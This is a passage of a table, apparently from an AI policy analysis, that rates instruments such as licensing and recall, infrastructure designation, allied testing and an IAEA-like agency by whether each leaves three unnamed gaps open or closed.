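| Licensing and recall | Largely closed for developers the law can reach, but not for models published abroad | Open | Partly closed: the developer gets reasons and a hearing, and users do too if the law includes them |
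| Infrastructure designation | Open, apart from better information and help | Open | Open |
| Duty to give access | Open | Largely closed for operators covered by the statute | Open |
| Shared testing among allies | Partly closed by earlier warnings | Open | Open |
| Bargaining or an access agreement among allies | Partly closed if market access depends on testing | Partly closed if the terms include infrastructure operators | Partly closed if the terms guarantee continued access |
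| IAEA-like agency | Partly closed if the major powers accept inspection | Partly closed if the agency shares access | Open unless members accept limits on their export orders |
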